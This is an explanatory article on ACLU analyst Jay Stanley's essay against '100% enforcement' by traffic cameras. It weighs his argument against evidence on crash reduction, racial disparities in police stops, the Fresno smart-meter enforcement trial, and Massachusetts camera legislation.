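# Jay Stanley on Automated Traffic Enforcement Cameras

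## What are traffic enforcement cameras, and what has Jay Stanley written about them?

Automated traffic enforcement is the use of cameras and sensors to detect traffic violations and issue tickets without an officer stopping the car. In the United States, it mostly involves red-light cameras, which photograph vehicles that enter an intersection after the signal has turned red, and speed cameras, which photograph vehicles traveling above a set speed. Two Arizona towns, Peoria and Paradise Valley, began using speed cameras in 1987, and New York City started the country's first red-light program in 1992.

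Jay Stanley is a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where he writes about surveillance, privacy and new technology and, according to the ACLU, edits its Free Future blog. He joined the ACLU in the summer of 2001 and had previously been an analyst at the research firm Forrester. He has written one essay about traffic cameras, *Extreme Traffic Enforcement*, for the ACLU. In it, he treats the cameras as a preview of automated law enforcement in general and argues that punishing every violation would be unjust.

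### From the sensor to the mailbox

A red-light camera uses the state of the traffic signal and sensors that monitor traffic just before the crosswalk or stop line. It photographs vehicles that fail to stop during the red phase. Many programs allow a grace period of up to half a second after the light changes, according to *Red light running*, a guide from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by auto insurers. Drivers who are already in the intersection when the signal changes, such as those waiting to turn left, have not run the light, but drivers who turn right on red without a full stop may have.

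The photograph shows a license plate, which identifies the owner by name and address. In *ACLU Urges Halt to Use of Red-Light Cameras* (2001), when the systems were still new to many cities, Barry Steinhardt, then the ACLU's associate director, described how the operator looks up the plate, finds the owner's address and mails a ticket there.

IIHS says it is standard practice for a trained police officer or authorized civilian employee to check every picture or video clip before a ticket is issued, to verify the vehicle's details and confirm a violation. The reviewer can dismiss a case, but only based on the images, because nobody has stopped the driver or heard an explanation.

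The notice then goes to the registered owner, who gets the ticket whoever was driving. Legislatures have written this rule, called owner liability, in two ways. Some presume that the owner was driving but let the owner tell the authorities that someone else was. New York instead treats a camera violation like a parking ticket, so the driver's identity doesn't matter. Under either version, the locality must offer an appeal. An owner might show that the car had been stolen, that the intersection lacked a legally required warning sign, or that the driver pulled forward to let an emergency vehicle through.

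In most states, a red-light camera ticket is a civil offense that adds no points to a license and doesn't affect insurance, but Arizona, California and Oregon treat it like a ticket from an officer. Fines may also be lower than for an ordinary traffic stop, according to *Speed and Red Light Cameras*, an overview from the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices.

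### What each device records

A speed ticket follows much the same path after the photograph, but the trigger is different. Most speed cameras measure a vehicle's speed at a single spot. Fixed cameras use radar or detectors in the road surface, while mobile ones, which operators place in parked cars, in containers or on poles, use radar or laser. If the reading passes a threshold, the device stores the date, time, location and speed along with a picture of the vehicle. IIHS's *Speed* puts the usual threshold at 10 or 11 mph over the posted limit, with less tolerance in places such as school zones. Cameras set this way are meant to let many speeders pass.

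Average-speed systems use cameras at two or more points to take time-stamped images of every vehicle that passes. Software reads the plates to match each car's images, then divides the distance between the cameras by the elapsed time to get the car's average speed. If the cameras are ten miles apart on a road with a 60 mph limit, a car that takes eight minutes to travel between them has averaged 75 mph, and braking briefly in front of either camera would hardly have lowered that figure. Police in Australia and the United Kingdom have used such systems.

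But the system must also record law-abiding drivers, at least long enough to do the calculation. In that respect it resembles an automated license plate reader (ALPR), a camera system that logs the plate, time and place of every passing vehicle, whether or not it broke a law. Police use plate readers for general investigations. In *License Plate Scanners Logging Our Every Move* (2011), Stanley drew on a *Washington Post* report to describe the District of Columbia's network, which had more than one reader per square mile. The city's police kept the records of innocent drivers for three years.

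Newer license plate readers, such as those from Flock Safety, a large vendor, also catalog a car's make, model, color, bumper stickers and even scratches. The ACLU describes a nationwide database that any police agency with a Flock contract can search. More than 80 law enforcement agencies in Massachusetts use some kind of plate reader, according to Streetsblog MASS's *For Privacy Advocates, License Plate Readers Are a Bigger Threat* (2026). The guest column contrasts enforcement cameras, which capture only cars that commit specific violations, with plate readers, whose data police can share without restriction.

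Will Barnow, an executive at the camera vendor Verra Mobility, made a similar point to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive: "There's no passive gathering of information." That is a fair description of red-light cameras and single-point speed cameras, but not of average-speed enforcement, which works by gathering information on everyone. Stanley starts with average-speed enforcement, writing in the ACLU essay that plate readers would make it simple to ticket anyone who got from one point to another faster than the speed limit allows.

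### How common the cameras are

In January 2026, 342 American communities had speed-camera programs, according to IIHS's *U.S. speed camera communities*. More than forty of them were in Florida. In 1995, only four communities nationwide had such programs. Red-light cameras have become less common. They operated in 351 communities at some point in 2025, and IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) reports a fall of more than a third since 2012. Common reasons cities gave for switching their cameras off were a drop in citations, trouble covering the program's costs, and local opposition.

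These figures show only roughly how many places have adopted cameras, because IIHS compiles them largely from media reports. They are a poor guide to the number of cameras, because an Ohio village counts as much as New York City, which has speed cameras in more than 700 school zones, and Hawaii's statewide program is a single entry.

According to GHSA's 2025 count, 19 states and the District of Columbia have passed laws permitting speed cameras, and 10 states have passed laws prohibiting them. For red-light cameras, 22 states and the District have laws permitting them, and nine states have laws prohibiting them. IIHS found speed cameras operating in 26 states that year, more than the 19 that permit them by law, partly because some localities run cameras where state law neither permits nor forbids them.

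NPR's *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash* (2026) reported in August that Florida, California, Hawaii, Michigan and Minnesota had all recently begun allowing speed cameras. San Francisco turned on California's first in 2025, Oakland followed in 2026, and Los Angeles is due to follow within months. Some drivers in these states have objected. Carlos Acosta, who spent 27 years with the Miami-Dade sheriff's office, got two school-zone tickets in the middle of the day, when the children were indoors. "I think it's a money grab," he told NPR. His complaint is more about the cameras' purpose than their accuracy, because at that hour they were enforcing the road's regular limit. Ted Hollander, a lawyer whose firm fights these tickets in court, called them "an illegal tax."

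Supporters respond with safety data and rules on how the revenue is spent. Raul Avelar, an engineer at IIHS, cited studies in which cameras cut speeding by 70 percent or more, and a Maryland study in which they reduced the likelihood of serious injury by 39 percent. The institute's summary of its research in Montgomery County, Maryland, gives a 19 percent reduction in the likelihood that a crash caused an incapacitating or fatal injury, and a further 30 percent reduction where operators moved the cameras along a stretch of road. Representative Laura Friedman, who wrote California's speed-camera law as a state legislator, said the revenue there must pay for safety improvements on the streets where the tickets originated.

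The federal government has become less supportive of the cameras. In December 2025 the Department of Transportation said that, under one of its main street-safety programs, it would approve camera grants only for school and work zones. In July 2026 the Federal Highway Administration dropped speed cameras from its list of "Proven Safety Countermeasures," and described the change as part of a review to align its recommendations with the Trump administration's priorities.

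### Stanley's writing on the subject

Stanley encountered this kind of anger in his first months at the ACLU. He recalls in the ACLU essay that in the summer of 2001, a business magazine invited the organization to submit an op-ed on red-light cameras. After it ran, people furious about the cameras sent many supportive letters, some containing checks. He tells the story to show that traffic enforcement is a touchier subject than other kinds of policing.

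Stanley names neither the magazine nor the author. The "we" in his account could mean Stanley himself, a colleague or several people, so the op-ed cannot count as his work. The closest surviving ACLU text is Steinhardt's statement, which ACLU's *Red Light Cameras* dates to August 23, 2001. In it, Steinhardt called for a halt to the cameras until cities had settled questions of due process and privacy. The ACLU had also issued a statement on red-light cameras in July 2000, a year before Stanley arrived.

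*Extreme Traffic Enforcement* came later, though its exact date is unclear. It was online by January 23, 2018, when Streetsblog NYC's *The ACLU's Dangerous Windshield Bias* (2018) quoted a passage and attacked Stanley for overlooking the people whom speeding drivers kill. But the essay is almost certainly several years older. It opens by mentioning "a recent post" on how plate readers could work with other databases to invade privacy. On May 18, 2012, Stanley had published a post about the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) recording plates on highways. By June 12, he mentioned two follow-up posts on plate readers in the ACLU's *Have State Legislators Staved Off DEA License Scanning On Utah Interstate?*. The essay seems to be the second of them.

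The essay is missing from the ACLU's lists of Stanley's posts for May 7 to 21, 2012, and June 12 to July 5, which leaves the three weeks between. It also refers to an earlier discussion of social norms, which may be Stanley's May 7 ACLU post, "Email, Companies and Social Norms." This evidence is consistent with late May or early June 2012 but doesn't establish the exact day. A date in that range would put the essay about a month after "Free Future!", the post that seems to have launched the blog, and close to when red-light camera programs in the United States began to decline. It would also mean that Streetsblog was responding to a piece more than five years old.

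Stanley probably also wrote the ACLU's *Commercial Data Scores For Police, Auto Security, and Online Bots*, since he wrote other installments of the same Friday links roundup. It criticizes some cities for letting private companies decide who gets a red-light ticket and take a share of the revenue. The passage uses "we," and Steinhardt's 2001 statement already included the complaint about revenue shares.

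Otherwise his writing about cameras on the road concerns plate readers. He wrote about Washington's network in the 2011 post and about the DEA in the 2012 posts, and has since written steadily about Flock and its competitors. In February 2026, the ACLU published his account of a Kansas town that used plate readers against a man who had written an op-ed, and his argument that plate readings should not be public data. That summer he published a guide to fighting the deployment of plate readers and a warning about companies other than Flock. None of his posts from November 2025 through February 2026, or from June through August 2026, is about speed or red-light cameras, although speed cameras were spreading to new states.

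Stanley's direct writing on traffic enforcement cameras consists of an essay of just over 600 words and, if he wrote the roundup, one more paragraph. The ACLU's most direct recent statement on speed cameras is in *Here's why we're alarmed by license plate readers* (2026), by the ACLU of Massachusetts rather than Stanley.

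## Why does Stanley think that punishing every traffic violation would be unjust?

Stanley thinks traffic law works only because officials don't enforce all of it. Officers make allowances for circumstances and let most ordinary speeding go. Detecting and punishing every violation would end those allowances, which he thinks would make tolerable rules oppressive.

### From plate readers to "play in the system"

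Stanley begins his ACLU essay by saying that plate readers that time cars and drones that watch from above either let police enforce some laws completely or soon will. He calls this "100% enforcement" and expects it to cause trouble. In Houston, he writes, support for a drone program collapsed after a senior law enforcement official acknowledged that police could use the technology for traffic enforcement.

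He then gives three reasons why people resent traffic enforcement more than other policing. Speeders get caught so rarely that a ticket amounts to bad luck. Towns use speed traps to raise money. And speed limits often have little to do with safety, since some very wide, straight roads have limits far below the speed people could safely drive. So people who would almost never break another law routinely speed. He adds that nearly everyone supports enforcement against really dangerous driving.

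The point about luck doesn't obviously support Stanley's argument, because if drivers resent tickets for falling at random, a camera that caught every speeder would remove the grievance. Stanley doesn't discuss this. He would also have to show that drivers reject the limits themselves, and would still reject them no matter how evenly the police applied them.

Stanley agrees with Cicero that "extreme justice is extreme injustice." Every complex society, he writes, has unwritten laws that people must follow and written laws that nobody really expects them to follow. Social practice and written law constantly adjust to each other, which requires some "play in the system," like the slack that lets a machine's parts move. Much of that slack comes from enforcement discretion, which is officials' freedom to overlook a violation because of the circumstances. Stanley says automated enforcement "blows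 all those subtleties out of the water."

Stanley works through one example. A friend was waiting at a red light when an emergency vehicle came up behind him, and he had to pull to the side and forward into the intersection to get out of its way. A strobe flashed while he waited there, and a week later a red-light ticket came in the mail. "No human law enforcement officer would have written that ticket," Stanley writes. He doesn't say whether the friend contested it.

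### Unusual cases and ordinary speeding

The friend's ticket supports only half of the argument. He broke the letter of the rule for a reason any officer would accept. Review and appeal exist for such cases, although a reviewer may never learn of an ambulance outside the frame, and an appeal takes the driver time. A city could ticket every genuine red-light runner and still cancel this ticket, so the story supports better review but is only weak evidence against full enforcement.

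Ordinary speeding raises a different problem, because the camera correctly records a violation, such as a driver doing 36 mph in a 30 mph zone in good weather with no excuse. Stanley objects, though less explicitly than this, that nobody expected the limit to be enforced so strictly, so a camera that tickets everyone at 31 mph in effect imposes a new law. A reviewer can't fix that by looking at the photographs; it requires raising the limit or allowing a tolerance above the existing one.

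Most American speed cameras have a built-in tolerance that keeps them well short of full enforcement, but officials can change it. In March 2021, Chicago began ticketing drivers at 6 mph over the limit, a change the City Council had approved as part of the annual budget. ProPublica interviewed Rodney Perry, a young entrepreneur who got eight speeding tickets that year, five of them for going 6 or 7 mph over. His case is much closer to what Stanley worries about than the friend's is.

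### An argument for inefficiency

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) supplies the theory that Stanley's short essay lacks. It divides law enforcement into surveillance (detecting a violation), analysis (working out who did it and whether they are guilty) and action (punishing them). Each step used to take officials time and money, so legislators could assume that the police would pursue only some violations, and they wrote laws with that leniency in mind. Automation removes the demands on time and money, but the laws still assume that leniency.

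As a remedy, they propose that whenever a government automates one of the steps, it should deliberately keep or add inefficiency and indeterminacy elsewhere in the process. Inefficiency here means the effort each case takes, and indeterminacy means that the outcome isn't fixed in advance, usually because a person might decide otherwise. For example, if cameras detect violations, people should interpret the images, and if a computer sends out the fines, people should hear the appeals.

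In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found that a computer continuously sampling a typical driver's speed could issue more than 500 tickets during an hour-long commute, or about one every seven seconds. Drivers on that route passed at most two police cars on a given day. That many tickets is absurd, but it shows that punishing "every" violation has no definite meaning until somebody decides how often to measure speed. An average-speed system would count the same drive as one violation or none. Even full enforcement depends on human judgment, which the system's designers exercise in advance.

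Human review can catch doubtful tickets, but this isn't quite the judgment about circumstances that Stanley has in mind. Hartzog and colleagues cite Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who spent a few hours every day checking the roughly 40 cars that the camera vendor had flagged. He rejected about 20 percent, mostly for problems with the evidence, such as a poor picture, a large vehicle blocking the line, or a case that was too close to call. Hartzog and colleagues also warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction. Iowa City went further than review and drafted an ordinance that would have removed most of the automation, by barring automated tickets unless an officer or parking attendant saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot.

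They go well beyond Stanley by defending the ability to break the law in general. Citing Thoreau and Martin Luther King Jr., they argue that social change sometimes depends on it. Stanley does not make that argument about speeding, and it would be hard to make.

### A trial in Fresno

Stanley ends by predicting that if police enforced every speed limit completely, Americans would have to change their behavior drastically, legislators would have to change the laws, or many people would find the system oppressive. He thinks some combination of the three is most likely. The closest thing to a test of this prediction involved lawn sprinklers.

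Fresno, California, allows summer lawn watering on only some nights of the week, and for years it relied on five part-time "water cops" to catch offenders. By 2013 it also had smart meters at every single-family home. As Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Man vs. Machine*, the rule was much like a speed limit. In the summer of 2016, 68 percent of households used more than 300 gallons in an hour when watering was illegal, and they put the inspectors' detection rate at 0.4 percent.

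Between July and September 2018, the researchers and the city ran a randomized experiment, with 88,904 households in the final analysis. They divided the households into 12 groups. In nine groups, the meters detected violations automatically, using a threshold of 300, 500 or 700 gallons an hour. In the other three, inspectors continued as before. Within each arrangement, some households faced the normal fines and others faced half or a quarter of those amounts. At the normal rate, a household received a warning for its first month with a violation, a $50 fine for the second and a $100 fine for the third. The city penalized each household for only one violation a month.

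The share of households fined rose from 0.1 percent under the inspectors to 14.3 percent under the meters, but violations fell by only 17 percent, from 3.7 to 3.1 per household per month, and water use fell by about 3 percent. In a given month, 47 percent of the households under automated enforcement still broke the rule at least once, compared with 51 percent of the others.

Complaints and disputes rose by 1,102 percent, but from a tiny base. Browne and colleagues count 1,747 extra calls of all kinds over the three months from about 40,000 automated households, or roughly four calls per hundred households. The calls still led the city to suspend penalties from August 1 to 12 while its staff caught up. Many residents also called their council members, some of whom worried about "Big Brother." Wealthier households and heavier water users complained the most. Cutting the fines made almost no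 difference to the number of calls, which suggests that money wasn't the main grievance, although Browne and colleagues caution that people may hardly have noticed the fines in so short a trial.

The city stopped issuing fines the day after the pilot ended and didn't resume until May 2020. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to halve the maximum penalty to $100, allow more hours of watering and raise the threshold to 400 gallons an hour. It also barred fines based on meter readings, so enforcement again depended on inspectors.

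All three of Stanley's outcomes occurred, though the change in behavior was modest. The council's most important decision, which he hadn't listed, was to keep a version of the rule and get rid of the machine. American cities that switched off their red-light cameras also kept the rule, since running a red light is still illegal there. Fresno's experience also casts some doubt on the idea that some slack makes automation acceptable. The city had built in a free warning, a generous threshold and a cap of one penalty a month, and people were still angry enough to end the program.

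Drivers may respond differently from gardeners. Sprinklers run on timers, and the authors suggest that automated enforcement would have larger immediate effects on behavior that people adjust often, such as their speed. New York's experience is consistent with this. NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior* reports that speeding violations fell by 75 percent over time, in a study of more than 1,800 school-zone cameras.

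### The people whom speeding drivers kill

Stanley's essay treats speeding as a matter between drivers and the state. Angie Schmitt objected in Streetsblog NYC that about 40,000 Americans die in crashes each year, that speeding is a factor in 10,000 of those deaths, and that Stanley gave them "zero consideration." This is a little unfair to him, because the passage she quotes makes an exception for "genuinely dangerous behavior." But she is right on her main point, since he never says how to tell dangerous speeding from the harmless kind and doesn't mention a single crash.

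The evidence that cameras prevent crashes has become much stronger since either of them wrote. In *Can speed cameras make streets safer?*, Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck (2025) studied the 2,000 speed cameras that New York City installed between 2014 and 2023. Because the city installed the cameras gradually, the researchers could compare how crashes changed after a camera arrived with how they changed over the same period in places without a new one, which helps separate the cameras' effect from citywide trends. Over the first seven months, collisions fell by 30 percent and injuries by 16 percent. The NYU study, which used other methods and a shorter period, found a smaller drop in crashes of 14 percent.

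The evidence on deaths comes from other cities. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Urban Speed Cameras on Traffic Safety* found fewer crashes, injuries and deaths on Philadelphia's Roosevelt Boulevard than expected from comparison roads. In Chicago, two University of Illinois researchers credited speed cameras with a 15 percent reduction in fatal and severe-injury crashes, according to ProPublica. *25 years of providing evidence on road safety interventions*, a review of work in Barcelona, reports 27 percent fewer injury crashes after two years but no effect on the city's arterial roads.

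The weakest part of Stanley's argument seems to be his remark about wide, straight roads with needlessly low limits. Bayness, Blair and colleagues (2026) come close to the opposite view in *Safe Roads for All*, a report by the ACLU and the Policing Project that Stanley did not co-write. They write that American officials conventionally base a limit on the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay within, whether or not it is the safest one. They cite an estimate that the higher limits states adopted from the mid-1990s caused 36,760 deaths over 25 years.

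This evidence doesn't settle the argument over full enforcement, because New York's cameras ticket only drivers going more than 10 mph over the limit. The studies show that automated enforcement with a wide tolerance prevents injuries, but not whether ticketing the driver at 31 mph would prevent more. A reader can accept all of Schmitt's evidence and still agree with Stanley that a city shouldn't punish every violation, but would find it much harder to share his apparent indifference to whether the cameras are there at all.

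### Who benefits from discretion

Stanley wants "human beings with good judgment" to decide when to let a violation go. But police officers don't extend this leniency equally. Hartzog and colleagues concede that preserving inefficiency often means preserving police discretion, and with it the harm that stereotyping does. Bayness and colleagues report that in Alabama, nearly 70 percent of 156 law enforcement agencies gave speeders more warnings than tickets. These warnings are an example of Stanley's "play in the system," and white drivers benefited from them disproportionately.

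In *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, Xu, Levinson and colleagues (2024) used cellphone location data to estimate the racial makeup of drivers on each street in Chicago. They compared it with the makeup of drivers whom police stopped and of those who got speed-camera tickets. On streets where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers made up 70 percent of police stops, according to *Study*, Ionescu's (2024) summary for the planning site Planetizen. Camera tickets roughly matched the mix of drivers on the road. Police stops in the city rose from fewer than 200,000 in 2016 to more than 570,000 in 2023, according to the University of Sydney's (2024) account of the research.

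The comparison is imperfect, partly because police reports list a driver's race, while researchers had to estimate it for camera tickets, as UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* explains. Police also stop drivers for broken taillights and expired registrations, so the gap doesn't measure how officers treat speeders in particular. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* comes closer to measuring that, because it adjusts for how much people drove and sped in each police beat. Across ten cities, police made somewhat more speeding stops in beats with larger non-white populations than the driving there explained. The average effect was barely statistically significant, and results varied widely by city. Mesa, Arizona, had a strong disparity, while Houston had the opposite pattern.

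ProPublica's analysis seems at first to contradict the Chicago study. Its reporters examined 3.1 million speeding and red-light camera tickets that Chicago residents received between 2015 and 2019. Majority-Black ZIP codes had 27 percent of the city's households but received about 38 percent of the tickets. Their households received around four tickets each, more than twice the rate in majority-white ZIP codes.

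Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues examined whether each group's share of a camera's tickets matched its share of the drivers passing that camera. ProPublica counted tickets by where people live, and some people have to drive farther, on faster roads, than others. Chicago had spread its cameras fairly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighborhoods, but the streets differed. In 2020, a camera on a four-lane stretch of West 127th Street, in a majority-Black area, issued 22,389 tickets for speeding by 11 mph or more. A camera on a two-lane stretch of West Montrose Avenue, with a pedestrian island and bright crosswalks, issued five. Both stretches had a speed limit of 30 mph.

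West 127th Street in Chicago is the kind of road Stanley had in mind when he wrote that speed limits can be too low for a road's design. It supports his observation that drivers ignore the limit on such roads, but raising the limit would be a strange remedy in a city where Black residents die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents. Chicago officials told ProPublica that the real solution was to rebuild such streets.

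The evidence about race weakens Stanley's case for trusting roadside officers much more than his case for leaving some violations unpunished, because a published tolerance gives every driver the same allowance. Stanley's friend would still need a person to hear his explanation, but that person can be a reviewer or hearing officer who did not stop the car.

Stanley doesn't appear to have replied to Schmitt or revisited the essay in light of the research on police stops. Unlike Stanley, his colleagues Bayness and others urge lawmakers to restrict discretion. They support speed cameras as an interim measure while cities redesign their roads, but they find the evidence for red-light cameras, the kind that caught Stanley's friend, too weak to justify widespread use.

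## Under what conditions are the cameras acceptable?

Stanley sets no conditions for using traffic cameras in his ACLU essay, although he criticizes speed traps that exist to raise money. The national ACLU and its state affiliates have asked for limits on data, an end to profit from tickets, accurate equipment and a fair way to contest a ticket. These groups disagree about whether any camera law can be good enough.

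The national ACLU was at first willing to accept the cameras. In July 2000, IIHS blamed drivers who try to beat red lights for more than 800 deaths and an estimated 200,000 injuries a year. The ACLU responded that it did not oppose cameras that captured only the images needed to enforce traffic laws. Thirteen months later, Steinhardt called for a halt. His privacy warnings closely match the earlier ones, so privacy alone probably doesn't explain the change. He had added two fairness objections, to owner liability and to contractors' shares of the fines.

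In May 2026, the ACLU of Massachusetts praised detailed rules in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to traffic regulation using road safety cameras* (2025). The bill, S.2344, would let cities and towns use cameras against speeding, running red lights, illegal right turns on red and blocking intersections. In early May, it was still with the Senate Ways and Means Committee, according to the Massachusetts Legislature. In July, the Senate instead added a narrower amendment by the bill's sponsor, William Brownsberger, to a $575 million economic development package. The package was heading into negotiations with the House, Deehan reported in *Massachusetts inches toward automated speed cameras* (2026). The amendment covers only speeding in school zones, work zones and specially designated safety zones (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026).

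### Limits on data

The ACLU's main fear about data is mission creep, the use of data or equipment for purposes beyond the one that justified it. In 2000, it cited a New Hampshire company that had tried to buy photos and personal information on about 22 million drivers in three states, until residents' complaints stopped the sales. In 2001, Steinhardt pointed to cameras on the Texas-Oklahoma border that had captured the plates of thousands of law-abiding people, who then faced questions about why they had crossed. These examples are a good reason to write limits into law, but neither involved a red-light camera, so they aren't evidence that cities have misused photographs from ticket cameras.

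The ACLU of Massachusetts accepts ticket cameras because it distinguishes them from plate readers. Kade Crockford, who directs its technology and justice programs, ended a Streetsblog MASS column by inviting people who oppose ticket cameras on privacy grounds to join the fight to regulate plate readers.

S.2344 would write that distinction into law. Cameras could take photographs only when a violation occurred, and never of the front of the car. Cities would have to destroy the images within 48 hours of the end of a case, and cities and their vendors could not share or sell the data except to process tickets. The ACLU of Massachusetts reports these rules but leaves out two exceptions. The state's registrar of motor vehicles would keep track of the infractions after the images were destroyed. A judge could also release an image for another case, such as a lawsuit over a crash, if it helped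 prove or disprove a relevant moving violation.

The Senate amendment loosens one of these rules. S.2344 limits when a camera system may "take" images, while the amendment limits when it may "retain" them. Under the amendment, a system could apparently photograph every passing car as long as it kept only the images of violators, and drivers would have to trust that it had deleted the rest. S.2344's stricter wording seems to rule out average-speed cameras, which have to photograph every car. The amendment also adds protections, including a ban on facial recognition. Crockford's column appeared about two weeks after the amendment but still discusses S.2344, so the affiliate's praise doesn't necessarily extend to the amendment's weaker wording.

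The New York Civil Liberties Union, the ACLU's state affiliate, has accepted cameras on similar terms. According to Streetsblog NYC, it agreed to bus-lane cameras after getting guarantees that the cameras would capture only bus-lane violations and that the images would not be stored indefinitely.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, believes that no policy can make networks of plate readers safe. Its 2026 position does not cover conventional red-light and speed cameras that keep no data on other drivers. EFF does not endorse those cameras, however, and warns that vendors may use contracts for them to market plate readers.

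Mission creep can also happen in reverse, when police use plate readers for traffic tickets. EFF cites a 404 Media report on a traffic ticket that the Georgia State Patrol issued in December 2025 with the help of a plate reader. Stanley had called speeding tickets an "obvious use" for plate readers years earlier.

### No profit from tickets

Steinhardt objected to what he called "bounty contracts," which gave the camera company a cut of the ticket revenue and so a reason to "game" the system. He also thought it fair to ask whether cities had chosen intersections and timed yellow lights for safety or for money. Stanley instead criticizes speed traps, writing that using them to raise revenue undercuts the legitimacy of safety efforts. This is the closest his essay comes to a condition for accepting cameras, but he offers it only as a reason that drivers resent tickets.

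In a statement written after July 2011, the ACLU of Connecticut described how these contracts can limit a government's choices. When Houston's voters voted to scrap the city's cameras, the contractor, American Traffic Solutions, claimed $25 million for breach of contract. In Tennessee, the same company sued Knoxville, and its competitor Redflex sued the town of Farragut, over a state law that banned ticketing drivers for illegal turns on camera evidence alone. The companies argued that their contracts required the municipalities to fine the drivers and share the money. Some contracts also penalize a city for waiving too many tickets, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law's *Speeding into the Future*, so the leniency that Stanley wants would cost such a city money.

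Both Massachusetts texts forbid tying vendors' pay to the number of tickets or the revenue from them. Cities could recover their costs, and any surplus would go to a state transportation fund. California's speed-camera law, AB 645, lets a city keep the surplus but requires it to spend the money within three years on traffic calming (physical changes that slow cars). A city that has taken no steps toward this by the third year loses access to the surplus, as Bayness and colleagues explain.

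They also point out that revenue should fall if a program is making drivers slow down, so it is a bad thing for a city to depend on. Chicago balanced its 2024 budget with a projected increase of $348 million, in large part from traffic-related fines and fees. But a city that gives up the profit has to be willing to pay for cameras that issue few tickets, because it still owes its vendor a flat fee when drivers obey the law. Trouble covering costs has already ended some red-light programs.

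### Accurate equipment

Steinhardt cited a San Diego court's finding that camera evidence was unreliable, but neither he nor Stanley proposed a testing standard. Better testing would not have helped Stanley's friend, whose car really was in the intersection.

Camera faults can last for years. In 2014, the *Chicago Tribune* examined more than four million red-light tickets issued in Chicago from 2007 onward and found that a malfunction had led the cameras to ticket thousands of drivers wrongly, according to the Berkeley Journal of Criminal Law. The wrongful tickets were probably a small share of the total, but they continued over seven years, and only the newspaper's investigation revealed the malfunction. Bayness and colleagues also cite news reports that speed cameras issued 1,200 false tickets in Atlanta and more than 1,400 in Harrisonburg, Virginia.

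The usual safeguard is calibration, which means checking the equipment against a known standard. The Berkeley journal found that cities' schedules ranged from weekly in Chicago to once a year in Washington and Denver. S.2344 would require an independent engineer or laboratory to check the cameras and any connected traffic signals at least once a year, so a fault could go unnoticed for months. The Senate amendment adds a check at least every 90 days, but the city or someone it chooses could do it.

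The amendment would also make cities report how many of each camera's tickets drivers successfully contested, and the state would post the figures online. This reporting may be the more useful safeguard, since a faulty camera could stand out in the figures even if it had passed its last inspection. But the amendment doesn't require refunds for drivers who paid before anyone found the fault.

### A fair way to contest a ticket

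Steinhardt argued that owner liability undermines the presumption of innocence, because the owner usually has to prove that someone else was driving. That can be difficult when the notice comes weeks later and the photograph shows only the back of the car. Andrew Schneider, then executive director of the ACLU of Connecticut, added that a driver stopped by an officer can explain the circumstances on the spot. His example, like Stanley's, was a driver moving out of the way of an emergency vehicle.

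Some judges have accepted the argument about the burden of proof. The Missouri Supreme Court struck down St. Louis's red-light camera program on such grounds in 2015. The ABA Journal's *Lawyer Wins Constitutional Challenge to Red-Light Ticket* reports that a judge in Pasco County, Florida, agreed with Thomas Filippone, a former insurance attorney, that New Port Richey could not fine him $158 without proving that he was the driver.

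A Broward County judge took the same view in an order that Florida news outlets reported in March 2026. According to WFTV, the judge held that red-light camera cases are "quasi-criminal," so the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt who was driving. Florida's statute instead leaves it to the owner to file an affidavit saying that someone else was driving. The judge found this unconstitutional and threw out the ticket, as News4JAX reported in *A South Florida judge ruled against a red-light camera ticket law* (2026).

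The order did not switch off Florida's cameras. Gene Nichols, a defense attorney, told News4JAX that it would affect enforcement around Jacksonville only if a district court of appeal upheld it or a higher court issued a statewide ruling. In mid-March, Newsradio 92.3's *Pensacola Police Monitoring Red Light Camera Ruling* reported that an appeal seemed likely. Police in Pensacola, which has 13 red-light cameras, said they would adjust if the law changed.

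Other Florida cases have had mixed results. In August, drivers who challenged school-bus and school-zone speed cameras faced dismissals and delays, LaGrone reported in *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* (2026). In November, however, a judge refused to dismiss a suit over how appeals of school-bus camera tickets are handled in Hillsborough County, according to LaGrone's *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed* (2026).

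A legislature can avoid much of this dispute by making the ticket a civil penalty, as California does for speed cameras under AB 645, and treating it like a parking ticket, as New York does. This addresses the constitutional objection better than the moral one, because a person who lends a car to a friend still has to pay the fine for the friend's violation.

To fully meet Steinhardt's objection, a city would need proof of who was driving, and the obvious proof is a photograph of the driver's face. S.2344 bans such photographs, and the ACLU of Massachusetts counts the ban among the bill's strengths. A city can't easily prove who was driving and also protect the driver's privacy, and the Massachusetts bill gives priority to privacy. In return, it limits the penalty to a fine of $25 to $150, with no entry on the owner's driving record and no insurance surcharge. That trade seems reasonable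 at $25 but would be much harder to defend at several hundred dollars.

Under S.2344, an owner could contest a ticket in writing or at a hearing and then ask a court to review the decision. The bill excuses anyone who broke the rule to let an emergency vehicle pass, so Stanley's friend should win, though he would still have to contest the ticket. The hearing officer could be an employee of the office that issued the ticket. Owners would have 60 days from the violation to object, but the city could take 30 of those days to mail the notice.

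The amendment is fairer on timing, since the city would have to mail most notices within 14 days. Owners would have 60 days from the notice to object in writing, although the 60 days to request a hearing would still run from the violation. But the amendment is harsher on people who don't pay. S.2344 would block the renewal of a car's registration after three unpaid tickets, while the amendment could block it after one, even though its standard fine is only $25.

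None of these procedures would help the drivers at the center of Stanley's argument, who really were going slightly too fast. A larger tolerance above the speed limit would. On a road with a 30 mph limit, S.2344 would allow a ticket at 35 mph, while the amendment would not allow one below 41 mph. On tolerance, the amendment comes much closer to the "play in the system" that Stanley wants to keep.

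### Disagreement within the ACLU

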